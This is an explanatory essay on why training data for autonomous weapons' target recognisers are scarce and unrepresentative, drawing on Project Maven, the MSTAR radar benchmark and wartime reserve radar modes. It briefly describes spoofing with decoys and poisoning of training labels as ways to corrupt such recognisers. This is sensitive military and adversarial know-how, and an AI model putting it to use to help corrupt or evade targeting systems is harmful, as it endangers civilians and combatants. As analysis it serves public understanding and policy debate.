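# Why military training data for autonomous weapons is scarce, and why spoofing and poisoning make it unreliable

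## How a weapon's recognition system learns, and what representative data means

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Many recent ones depend on machine learning. Engineers give a program thousands of labelled images, called training data, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it names most of the images correctly. They do not write rules for what a missile launcher looks like. Militaries struggle to get enough training data because wars are rare and enemies hide their equipment. They also struggle to trust the data they have, because an enemy can tamper with what a sensor records or with the stored files.

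### Weapons, recognisers and decision aids

US military policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A United Nations expert group spent three years on a similar definition. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In September 2026 the group's chair explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the agreed wording depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. No treaty has followed. In November the conference agreed only to keep working for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling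 to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

None of this wording requires the weapon to learn anything. The lawyer Aurel Sari compares two Israeli weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives on radars, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile radar signatures. The SPICE-250 bomb has a mode that learns the features of target types before a strike and matches what its camera records against them. Both can pick a target alone, but only the SPICE-250 has a training-data problem in the full sense. (The Harpy's library can still be out of date.)

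A target recogniser is the trained model inside a system like the second one. It finds and identifies objects in sensor data, whether or not a human makes the final decision to fire. The same recogniser could steer a munition or just draw a box on an operator's screen. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes the latter use, in which software points out notable objects but cannot act on them.

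A decision-support system ranks targets, proposes plans or summarises intelligence for a commander. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel among the deployed examples. Whether a military is using a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon matters a great deal legally, but it matters less for the data. A model can mistake a bus for a launcher in either kind of system, although the chance that a person catches the mistake differs.

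### One image, from sensor to retraining

Suppose an aircraft flies past a mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood. What it brings home depends on the sensor. The main kinds are these:

- A camera records visible light, so it needs daylight and clear air.
- An infrared sensor records heat, so a warm engine or a human body stands out in the dark.
- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected while the sensor moves, and works at night and through cloud.
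- Signals interception produces no picture. A passive receiver picks up the transmissions of radars, radios and phones.

If the aircraft carries SAR, the radar scans several square kilometres and the launcher fills a tiny part of the image, so engineers cut out a small square around it. MSTAR, an American set of vehicle images from the 1990s that researchers still use as a benchmark, has a resolution of 0.3 metres, so a launcher twelve metres long is about forty dots from end to end.

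Next, an analyst has to label the image "launcher". This is hard because a radar image shows which surfaces reflect radio waves and looks little like a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling usually takes an expert, and that faint reflections, partly hidden vehicles and similar-looking types lead to omissions and wrong labels. It also reports that measured SAR data cost considerably more to acquire than optical images. MSTAR has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, and ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese dataset, has 194,324 images of forty types.

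During training, the program scores each image for every type of object it is set up to recognise. A formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those scores are from the analyst's label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that number. The process repeats many times over the whole collection. A complete recogniser first detects places in a large scene where a target may be, then classifies what is there.

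Engineers test a model by keeping some labelled images out of training and counting its errors on them. If those images come from the same flights as the training images, a good score shows only that the model works on those flights. Zhou and colleagues find that recent methods score close to the maximum on MSTAR under its standard conditions, but that models trained under those conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor setting changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, in which a developer trains a system on data from many climates but tests and tunes it only in temperate Europe. The repeated tuning fits the system to Europe and worsens its performance in other places, even though the training data included them.

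When the weapon is used, its sensor records a launcher that was not in the training data, and the recogniser returns a label with a confidence score. Sari points out that humans have already decided which category of object counts as a target, built the profile and set how confident a match must be. If the weapon selects its own targets, the machine alone classifies this particular object as a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

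Finally, the images recorded in use are sent home, analysts label some of them, and engineers retrain the model on the enlarged collection. That collection now includes the image of the launcher at the edge of the wood alongside images of whatever the enemy chose to display.

### What "representative" means

Representative data are examples that cover the objects, conditions and enemy behaviour the system will meet in use, in roughly the right proportions. The mathematical version is short. Write $x$ for the sensor data and $y$ for the true label. Each setting has a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which gives how often each combination of image and label turns up. Training picks the model $f$ that makes the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ collected examples small:

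$$\hat R_{\text{train}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

With enough examples, this average comes close to the model's expected loss under $P_{\text{train}}$. A commander wants a low expected loss under $P_{\text{use}}$, which the formula does not include. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model optimised for one distribution may therefore do much worse on another. The data are representative when $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\approx P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$.

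Suppose a recogniser misses 2% of launchers in the open and 40% of launchers under camouflage nets. If 95% of the test images show launchers in the open and the rest show them under nets, the measured miss rate is 3.9%, which looks fine. If the enemy then keeps 70% of its launchers under nets, the same model's miss rate rises to 28.6%.

Whether a dataset is representative depends on how it will be used, so an archive that suits one war can be misleading in the next. UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly says that the data an autonomous system collects in the field must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. It expects conflict to make these requirements hard to meet, and concludes that some failures are certain to happen and impossible to foresee.

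### When the conditions, the proportions or the objects change

A difference between $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{use}}$ is a distribution shift. Three kinds matter here, though papers name them inconsistently. For example, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats the arrival of new classes as "concept shift", while Liu and colleagues treat it as a form of label shift.

A familiar model of launcher may appear in new conditions, such as in snow or at a steeper radar angle. Researchers usually call this covariate shift, in which $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same. SAR is especially prone to it, because a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call the general weakness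 brittleness, and note that a model may fail because of a change that a human would consider irrelevant.

Label shift occurs when the proportion of each class, $P(y)$, changes but the way objects in each class look, $P(x\mid y)$, does not. Suppose the training archive is half launchers and half trucks, and the recogniser catches 95% of launchers and mistakes 5% of trucks for launchers. On the archive, 95% of its launcher alarms are correct. On a real road network, there may be 99 trucks for every launcher. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser would then flag 95 launchers and 495 trucks, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

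A recognition system may also encounter an object that was never in its training data. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) defines a novel class as one that appears only in the test data. For example, a launcher that an army first shows on the opening day of a war is a novel class for everyone else's recognition systems.

The standard repair for a known shift is to reweight the old data. Each training example gets a weight in the loss, and Liu and colleagues give the weight as a ratio:

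$$w(x,y)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

Examples that are more common in use than in the archive get more weight. When only the proportions have changed, the appearance terms $P(x\mid y)$ cancel and the weight is $P_{\text{use}}(y)/P_{\text{train}}(y)$. In the truck example, every launcher image gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and every truck image gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A model retrained with these weights needs much stronger evidence to classify anything as a launcher, so it will miss more launchers, but its alarms will be useful again. Reweighting works here because the archive already had all the information needed about what trucks and launchers look like, and only their proportions were wrong.

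Reweighting cannot correct for the new launcher, because the launcher's probability in the training data is zero and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The loss is a sum over collected examples, and since none of them shows the launcher, changing their weights cannot add it, so someone has to collect an image of it.

New conditions are an intermediate case. If the archive contains some images of launchers under nets, giving them extra weight in training helps, though perhaps not by much. Suppose ten of 200 launcher images show launchers under nets. To match a battlefield where 70% of launchers are under nets, those ten images must carry 70% of the total weight. The model will then learn a good deal about those ten nets, which may not help it recognize launchers under other nets.

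Computing the weights also requires knowing $P_{\text{use}}$, which is a serious problem in war. Reweighting methods typically rely on a small labelled sample from the conditions of use, according to *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026), and researchers usually evaluate them under controlled shifts where such a sample is available. A military has no such sample before the first day of fighting.

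### Confident and wrong

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95 in 100 of the labels it gives with 95% confidence should be correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gives every label 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it is calibrated but still mislabels 40% of the images.

Distribution shift can ruin calibration without any visible sign. If the truck-and-launcher recogniser attaches 95% confidence to each alarm, that figure is correct on its archive. On the road network its confidence is still 95%, but only 16% of its alarms are correct.

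The problem is worse for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows, raises the number $e$ to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that the outputs add up to 100%. Suppose it knows only launchers, trucks and tanks, and a mobile crane drives into view, a heavy truck with a long boom on its back. If the raw scores are 6 for launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for tank, the exponentials are roughly 403, 7 and 3, so the output is 98% launcher. The classifier has no option for "none of these", so it divides the full 100% among the three classes it knows. The 98% means only that the crane resembles a launcher far more than it resembles a truck or a tank.

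*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that networks for SAR images are known to fit their training data too closely and become overconfident, which makes unknown targets harder to pick out. The same fault appeared in a US Air Force test of a missile recogniser. A weapon with a preset confidence threshold can therefore accept an unfamiliar object, such as a crane, as a target.

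### Four problems that people confuse

"Bad data" can mean at least four things, and the remedies differ.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | Where it enters the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few data | The examples are genuine but there are not enough to learn from or test on | Collection and labelling |
| Unrepresentative data | The examples differ from what the system meets in use | Collection; the damage appears in use |
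| Spoofing | An enemy feeds misleading inputs to a system that is already trained | Use |
| Poisoning | An enemy alters or plants training data so that the model learns something false | Collection, labelling, stored training data or retraining |

Scarce data and unrepresentative data are separate problems. A million images of launchers on parade are plentiful but don't represent launchers on a battlefield, and adding more parade images wouldn't change that. Forty images drawn at random from the actual battlefield are representative but too few. If the true error rate is 10%, a test on forty images can easily give anything from nearly zero to about 20%, and more images drawn the same way would narrow that range. Both problems can occur without an enemy interfering with the data, although an enemy who hides equipment makes both worse.

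Spoofing fools the recogniser without changing the model's parameters, so once the enemy removes a decoy such as an inflatable launcher, the recogniser works as it did before. Poisoning alters the parameters themselves. Every copy of the model then has the fault, which may stay hidden until a particular pattern appears in the input.

Published work does not always distinguish spoofing from poisoning. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a UNIDIR primer (Kostopoulos, 2019), lists a well-known experiment under data poisoning at the collection stage. Researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network for self-driving cars failed to recognise it. But the network was already trained and the stickers changed only its input, so this is spoofing in the sense used here. The primer's other two entry points, tampering with stored training data and changing labels so that an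 ambulance counts as a valid target, are poisoning in the strict sense.

Spoofing and poisoning are easy to confuse because a spoofed image can end up in the data used for retraining. For example, a recogniser may mistake an inflatable launcher for a real one, and a hurried analyst may confirm the label when reviewing the day's recordings. This is poisoning if the enemy planned it and an ordinary labelling error if not. Either way, a model retrained on the image learns to treat the decoy as a real launcher.

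## Why the data are scarce before an enemy does anything

A military would be short of training data even if its enemy hid nothing and tampered with nothing. Armed forces and their suppliers do record enormous amounts. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, calls military data "simultaneously both abundant and scarce". Much of what is recorded shows ordinary places on ordinary days, but training a recogniser requires labelled pictures of particular weapons in the conditions of a war that hasn't started.

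### Few wars and few angles

Wars are rare, and a military's archive mostly reflects the ones it has fought. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its founders had a future war with China in mind, but no footage of such a war existed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that the first data came from the Middle East because American drones were flying there.

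Peacetime collection helps with some objects. In 2023 the United States began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting software could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Manson, accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the amount of data. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. A destroyer is also an unusually easy subject because it is huge and sails in open water. A mobile missile launcher can spend most of peacetime in a garage, and nobody can record the wartime reserve modes that an army leaves switched off until it fights.

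Companies that build driverless cars can send out more cars when they need more pictures. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to film from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Militaries may have plenty of overhead images from satellites and drones but very few from other angles, because commanders had no use for them. Overhead images don't show how a launcher looks from low and to the side, where a munition might approach.

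### The Air Force test of 2021

A recogniser that has worked with only a narrow set of images may do poorly on different ones. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an Air Force test of an experimental recogniser. It first worked with images of one surface-to-surface missile, taken at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time.

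Simpson was more worried by the program's 90% confidence scores and called it "confidently wrong". Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also didn't say publicly how many images were tested, and 25% accuracy on a dozen images would be weak evidence. The gap between 90% confidence and 25% accuracy is still alarming. Even a threshold of 80% confidence would probably have let most of the wrong answers through. The test is now five years old and the program was experimental, so the 25% figure doesn't show how accurate current systems are. Maven's record is better evidence of whether the problem lasted.

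### Project Maven away from the desert

The public figures on Maven come mostly from journalists and do not all measure the same thing. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be true, because a program can find most of the vehicles in a scene and still raise more false alarms than correct detections, particularly where vehicles are rare.

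The models performed worse when the scenery changed. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines. Manson attributes the drop to different objects and a largely green background. In Ukraine in early 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off.

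American officers then gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better models, as Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The suppliers retrained their models on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the scores began to recover. By May, three months into the war, an American headquarters was regularly sending the Ukrainians possible targets that Maven had helped to find. So this kind of shortage can ease within months if the enemy's vehicles are in the open. But that is too slow for the opening days of a war, and the retraining only partly fixed the problem. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, or 1,000 in a search area ten kilometres by ten.

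Maven's team struggled to compare it with human analysts because they had no baseline for human performance, Manson says. In the best-known comparison, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. Maven took less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. During a live raid, an algorithm also spotted someone in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. But people tend to retell the successes, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software was also identifying trees as people.

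Weather complicates the comparison further. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers using Maven in US Army exercises noticed an algorithm got worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. But people also see less in snow or fog. Testing whether bad weather hurts the software more would require giving analysts and software the same scenes in clear and bad weather, and counting false alarms as well as misses.

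### Data that nobody can use

Some data are missing because the military deleted them or stored them in a form that developers couldn't use. When the Maven team started, it had several years of old drone video, but the recordings were stored in cupboards and the team couldn't get them to work with its systems. The US Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 aircraft, which hunt submarines, after every mission. Maven's engineers discovered this when they tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, and the navy resisted before giving them the data.

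Because of secrecy, much of the remaining data is split across separate systems. Vasankari explains that many military systems have no direct or indirect connection to the internet, which protects them from hackers but also makes it difficult to copy their data into a training collection. Some of the division is deliberate, so that a spy who steals one part doesn't get the rest. Pooling the data would therefore help engineers but make a leak more damaging.

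Incompatible formats make sharing slow even when the rules allow it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for connecting about 50 US Air Force programmes, listed them among the toughest problems of his job. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, has said that before software like it existed, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cukor has an obvious interest in showing a large improvement, but it is plausible that the software reduced the time spent gathering data. Maven now displays data from well over a hundred sources on one map. This helps analysts more than engineers, who also need stored originals and labels for training. Vasankari notes that militaries often save the analysed result without the raw recording, or save the recording but not the operator's interpretation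 of it.

### Labels, and the truth after a strike

Anyone can label a photograph of a bird or a stop sign, and the internet supplies thousands or millions of examples. Labelled data from military sensors are often scarce by comparison (Whitty, 2022, *The Battle with Data*), so the military has to organise the labelling itself. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, but they were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, to varying degrees. The American agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, but Manson says problems remain.

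Labelling is expensive because it takes so much time. Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a minute per image, which is optimistic for a radar image or a half-hidden vehicle, that is about 167 hours, or a month's work for one analyst. Maven had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, before the team cut them to two dozen for Ukraine. If none of them had shared images, labelling would have taken one analyst about 125 years.

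A second person can check the label on a stop sign by looking again, but an analyst's label on a target may be a guess that only a visit to the site could confirm or correct, and the site is usually in enemy hands. A strike may also destroy the evidence. If nobody establishes what the object was, the image goes back into the training data with the original guess as its label.

Strike records also omit everything the recogniser failed to detect. Suppose it flags 50 objects as launchers, the military strikes them all, and later intelligence confirms that 40 of them, or 80%, were launchers. If the area contained 60 launchers, the recogniser missed a third of them. If it contained 400, it missed 90%. The strike records are identical in both cases, so we can't calculate the miss rate from them.

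This makes claims about the system as a whole hard to judge. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That doesn't show that Maven made targeting worse, but anyone who claims an improvement needs to know what the strikes hit, and often that information doesn't exist or isn't public.

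### Data that were once correct

Even a carefully checked label can become outdated. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile strike on an elementary school killed more than 150 people. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, say that human analysts missed the changes.

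Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error. That seems right for a program that compares new images with old ones. But a recogniser trained on the old label would have repeated the mistake by classifying the whole compound as military.

Equipment changes as well. Armies repaint vehicles, add armour and buy new types, and the military training the AI model replaces its own sensors. Whitty concludes that a military model needs repeated retraining and retesting, much as a pilot must stay qualified. A military therefore never finishes collecting data, and an archive that was adequate five years ago may need new pictures of everything in it.

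### MSTAR and the 99% score

The radar benchmark MSTAR is named after Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, a programme the US Air Force ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 1995 and 1996, Sandia National Laboratories flew a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sensor past ten types of parked vehicle and recorded them from all sides: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, a mobile anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. All except the bulldozer are Soviet designs, and none is a missile launcher.

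Researchers still use MSTAR because it is free and because nearly everyone before them used it, which lets them compare a new method's score with thirty years of others. Collecting a replacement requires an aircraft, a radar and many foreign armoured vehicles, which few universities have.

Many methods now score above 99% under the standard conditions, in which the model trains on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and is tested on images taken from 15 degrees. The radar is the same, and most of the test vehicles are the same individual vehicles used in training. The vehicles stand in the open, without camouflage nets. Each image is a small square with a vehicle in the middle, so the model doesn't have to find it, and the vehicle always belongs to one of the ten types. A model can score well partly by recognising the ground where a particular vehicle stood.

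So a score of 99% shows that a method can separate ten known vehicles under almost unchanged conditions. This is a reasonable first test, and a method that fails it probably isn't worth pursuing. But the weaker results that Zhou and colleagues reported under changed conditions suggest that passing it is very little evidence that the method could recognize a launcher at the edge of a wood.

### How many images would be enough?

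Suppose a recogniser that uses a camera has to know ten vehicle types. Each can point in 36 directions, one for every ten degrees. The camera may look from 4 angles, against 5 backgrounds, at 4 states of camouflage, in 3 kinds of weather. The number of combinations is

$$10\times 36\times 4\times 5\times 4\times 3 = 86{,}400$$

and at 20 images each, the collection needs 1,728,000 labelled images. MSTAR would cover little of this. Weather hardly matters to radar, which reduces the grid to 28,800 combinations. Even if we credit MSTAR with every direction and all four angles for every vehicle, it fills only 1,440 of them, or 5%.

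The estimate of 1.7 million images is too high, though, because models generalise between combinations. A network that has seen a truck at 40 and 60 degrees will usually recognise it at 50, and some of what it learns about snow from trucks carries over to tanks. In the most favourable case, the six factors would be independent, and the model would need to see every value of each factor but not every combination. Each image shows one value of every factor, so 720 images could include each of the 36 directions 20 times and every other value at least as often. The true requirement is somewhere between 720 and 1.7 million images, which is too wide a range to be useful.

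Maven's figure of about 10,000 images per algorithm suggests that the number needed is well below the top of that range. The full grid would require 172,800 images of each vehicle type, about seventeen times as many. Simulated radar images can also fill some of the gaps.

But generalisation cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the training data altogether. A model trained on dusty yellow ground has no green examples to generalise from in the jungle, and Maven's scores fell as a result. The factors also interact. A camouflage net may hide the features that distinguish a launcher from a truck, so a model that has seen bare launchers and netted trucks may still fail on netted launchers. Interpolating between viewing directions is also riskier with radar, because radar is sensitive to small changes of angle.

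Generalisation saves much less on testing. Engineers can hope that a model copes with netted launchers in fog, but to know it they need pictures of netted launchers in fog. Twenty of them are not many. If the model gets all twenty right, its true miss rate for that combination could still be as high as 14%, because a model that misses 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score:

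$$(1-0.14)^{20}\approx 0.05$$

Real archives also don't fill the grid evenly. Ten minutes of drone video at 30 frames a second yields 18,000 images, but if they all show one parked truck on one afternoon, they fill a handful of combinations at most. An archive can therefore grow to millions of images while most of the grid stays empty.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

The grid above includes only the six factors its designer thought of. It leaves out battle damage, which turned out to matter in Ukraine. Adding battle damage with just two states, intact and damaged, doubles the number of combinations, and there is no obvious point to stop adding factors.

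*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR study, argues that some data failures are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate. Its reasoning is roughly that engineers build and check a system on a limited sample of data, and a battlefield always varies more than the sample. The system will therefore eventually meet conditions that nobody tested, and some of those will make it fail. Engineers can't list these conditions beforehand, because they could test for any condition they had thought of.

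We can be almost certain that a system will fail without knowing which condition will cause the failure. Suppose it will meet 1,000 untested conditions, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious error. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%, even though the system will probably cope with any particular condition.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the study, shows why the difference matters to soldiers. They can watch for an error found in testing, such as a camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

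The argument establishes that failures will occur but not how often, and a system with unforeseeable failures could still make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Human organisations also have failures that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", as the Iranian school shows, although Holland Michel claims in a statement from UNIDIR that such failures are unique to autonomous systems. A stronger reason for concern is that every weapon running the same model will make the same mistake, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones.

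The argument does not apply to every failure. Maven failed in the February snow of Ukraine and the green jungle of the Philippines because its models had not been trained on suitable images. Both conditions were predictable, and better data collection could have prevented much of the trouble. Holland Michel asks how anyone can hold people accountable for a failure that no existing test could have revealed. That question is hard to answer for the radiators, but it does not apply to predictable conditions such as snow.

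## Why adversaries withhold data and change what they show

Maven's software failed in the Ukrainian snow because nobody had trained it on snow, a gap no enemy had caused. Armies create other gaps in military data deliberately. They know their rivals are recording them, so they choose which radars to switch on, which vehicles to drive out of the garage and which tactics to rehearse when a satellite passes overhead.

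### The incentive to hide

The argument that enemies make the data worse, and not just scarcer, goes like this:

1. A recogniser needs examples of the equipment and behaviour that the enemy will use in war.
2. The enemy controls much of what anyone can observe before the war.
3. The enemy gains by hiding whatever matters most.
4. So the training data lack examples in proportion to their military value.

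Representative data must resemble the conditions in which a system will be used, so training data for autonomous weapons must include wartime examples. An enemy can control only some of what others observe, and how much it controls varies a lot by type of equipment.

An army or navy can gain an advantage by hiding what it can do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States concealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War because it feared that the Soviet navy would develop countermeasures. The Soviet navy did so after a spy ring revealed the secret. Until then, even a large Soviet archive of American naval activity would have lacked the information that Soviet submarine captains most needed.

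### Chosen gaps and random gaps

Suppose a radar has ten modes, or ways of transmitting, and an opponent has recorded eight of them. The opponent's recogniser identifies 95% of signals in those eight modes and none in the other two. If the opponent missed those two by accident, they probably account for about a fifth of the radar's wartime signals, and the recogniser would identify 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, of all signals. If the radar's owner held them back for the war, they might account for four-fifths of the signals on the first night, and the recogniser would identify only 19%. A test on peacetime recordings would give 95% in both cases.

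Recording more signals helps when data is missing by chance but does little when it is withheld on purpose. Suppose the opponent records another 10,000 signals over a year and finds no new mode. If wartime signals came from the same distribution as peacetime ones, the opponent could be 95% confident that unrecorded modes made up less than about 3 in 10,000 signals. But if the army never transmits its reserved modes in peacetime, the recordings would be the same whether it had none or twenty.

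*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li et al., 2020) studies a civilian version of this missing-data problem. Applicants to American colleges can take either of two admission tests. Some take both and report only the better score, and the college can't tell them from applicants who took one. If it admits everyone who reports a single high score, it also admits people who hid a low one. Similarly, an observer can't tell an army with no reserved modes from one that hides them well.

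Krishnaswamy and colleagues solve the college's problem by designing classifiers that give applicants no reason to hide anything. In one design, no reported score can lower an applicant's total, so leaving one out never helps. This works because applicants want something the college can grant, whereas a military has nothing comparable to offer an enemy radar crew. The college also starts with past records from which nothing was withheld and faces withholding only from new applicants, while a military's past records are already incomplete.

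### Wartime reserve modes

American military doctrine has a name for data of this kind. Wartime reserve modes are characteristics and operating procedures of radars, radios, weapons and similar systems that help in war if opposing commanders don't know or understand them, but that "could be exploited or neutralized if known in advance". Forces keep them for war or an emergency and use them "seldom, if ever" before then. Fountain and Humbert (2021), in *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, repeat this definition and think it extremely unlikely that anyone will observe many such modes outside a real conflict. (They work for Rohde & Schwarz, which sells equipment for recording and simulating signals, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The definition alone supports the same conclusion.)

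An aircraft has to identify a radar from its pulses. The receiver measures each pulse's frequency, length and other properties, groups the pulses that seem to come from one transmitter, and works out their pattern, including the interval between them. A computer then compares this pattern with a stored library of radar patterns. Suppose the library lists a missile-guidance radar that transmits between 9.0 and 9.2 gigahertz with a pulse every 100 microseconds. If the signal matches, the computer identifies the radar and can retrieve the jamming technique engineers prepared for it.

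Now suppose the radar's crew switches to 9.6 gigahertz and varies the interval between pulses. No library entry matches the signal, and Fountain and Humbert point out that the library has no countermeasure for it either. Library matching works only if somebody has already observed the signal, according to *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), which describes work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

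A trained classifier learns such patterns from labelled recordings, but it can only assign labels from its training data. Adding a new label means collecting and labelling examples, then retraining. An unknown mode can therefore cause a worse error in a plain classifier than in a library. The library search returns no match, which at least warns the crew, but the classifier may assign a wrong label with high confidence, just as the classifier trained only on launchers, trucks and tanks labelled a crane a launcher.

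An American F-35 may have encountered a war reserve mode in 2022. Between February and May, twelve F-35s flew from a base in Germany and recorded signals from air defences without crossing into Ukraine or Russia. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), the wing's commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, says intelligence showed that a site held an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, but the jet didn't identify it as one. He said the system was "potentially" in a war reserve mode that the Americans hadn't seen before. The jet flagged the object, and after troops updated the data and loaded them back into the aircraft, NATO aircraft could recognise and locate the system.

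The word "potentially" matters because an ordinary setting that nobody had yet recorded would have produced the same result. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Intelligence had already identified what was at the site, so the new recording came with a label, and nobody was firing at the aircraft. A munition searching for the same radar on the first night of a war might have neither advantage.

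### Recognising that a signal is new

Casterline and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They trained a neural network to assign each signal a position in a many-dimensional space rather than a type, so that signals of the same type are close together and those of different types are far apart. A signal of an unknown type should then fall in an empty region.

The training uses three signals at a time. Two of them, $a$ and $p$, are of the same type, and the third, $n$, is of a different type. If $f$ gives a signal's position on the map, the loss is

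$$\max\big(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert+\alpha,\ 0\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin that the engineers choose. Suppose the margin is 1 and the two signals of the same type are 0.5 apart. If the third signal is 2 away, the sum is −0.5, so the loss is zero and the parameters stay as they are. If it is only 1.2 away, the loss is 0.3, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to pull the matching pair together or push the third signal away.

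After training, the team fitted a boundary around the area each known type occupies. Any signal outside all the boundaries counts as unidentified. A second program then searches the unidentified signals for dense clusters, each of which may be a new type.

The team tried this on about 2.5 million computer-generated radio signals of 24 types, which differ in how they carry information on a radio wave. The network trained on 22 types, without the other two, including the FM used in broadcasting. When signals were ten times as strong as the noise, 90% of the FM signals and 88% of the other unseen type landed in new clusters of their own. Most of the rest were left unidentified, so the network rarely mistook them for a familiar type. But the search also produced a third new cluster, made up of misplaced signals from the known types.

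This method is a good answer to the claim that a trained system must misidentify whatever it hasn't seen. It also lets engineers add a new type without retraining the whole network, which is often impractical once the equipment is in the field. The test was fairly easy, though, because it used simulated communications signals rather than radar, with roughly 100,000 examples of each type. A radar crew might use a reserve mode for only a few seconds, so far fewer examples of it might be available.

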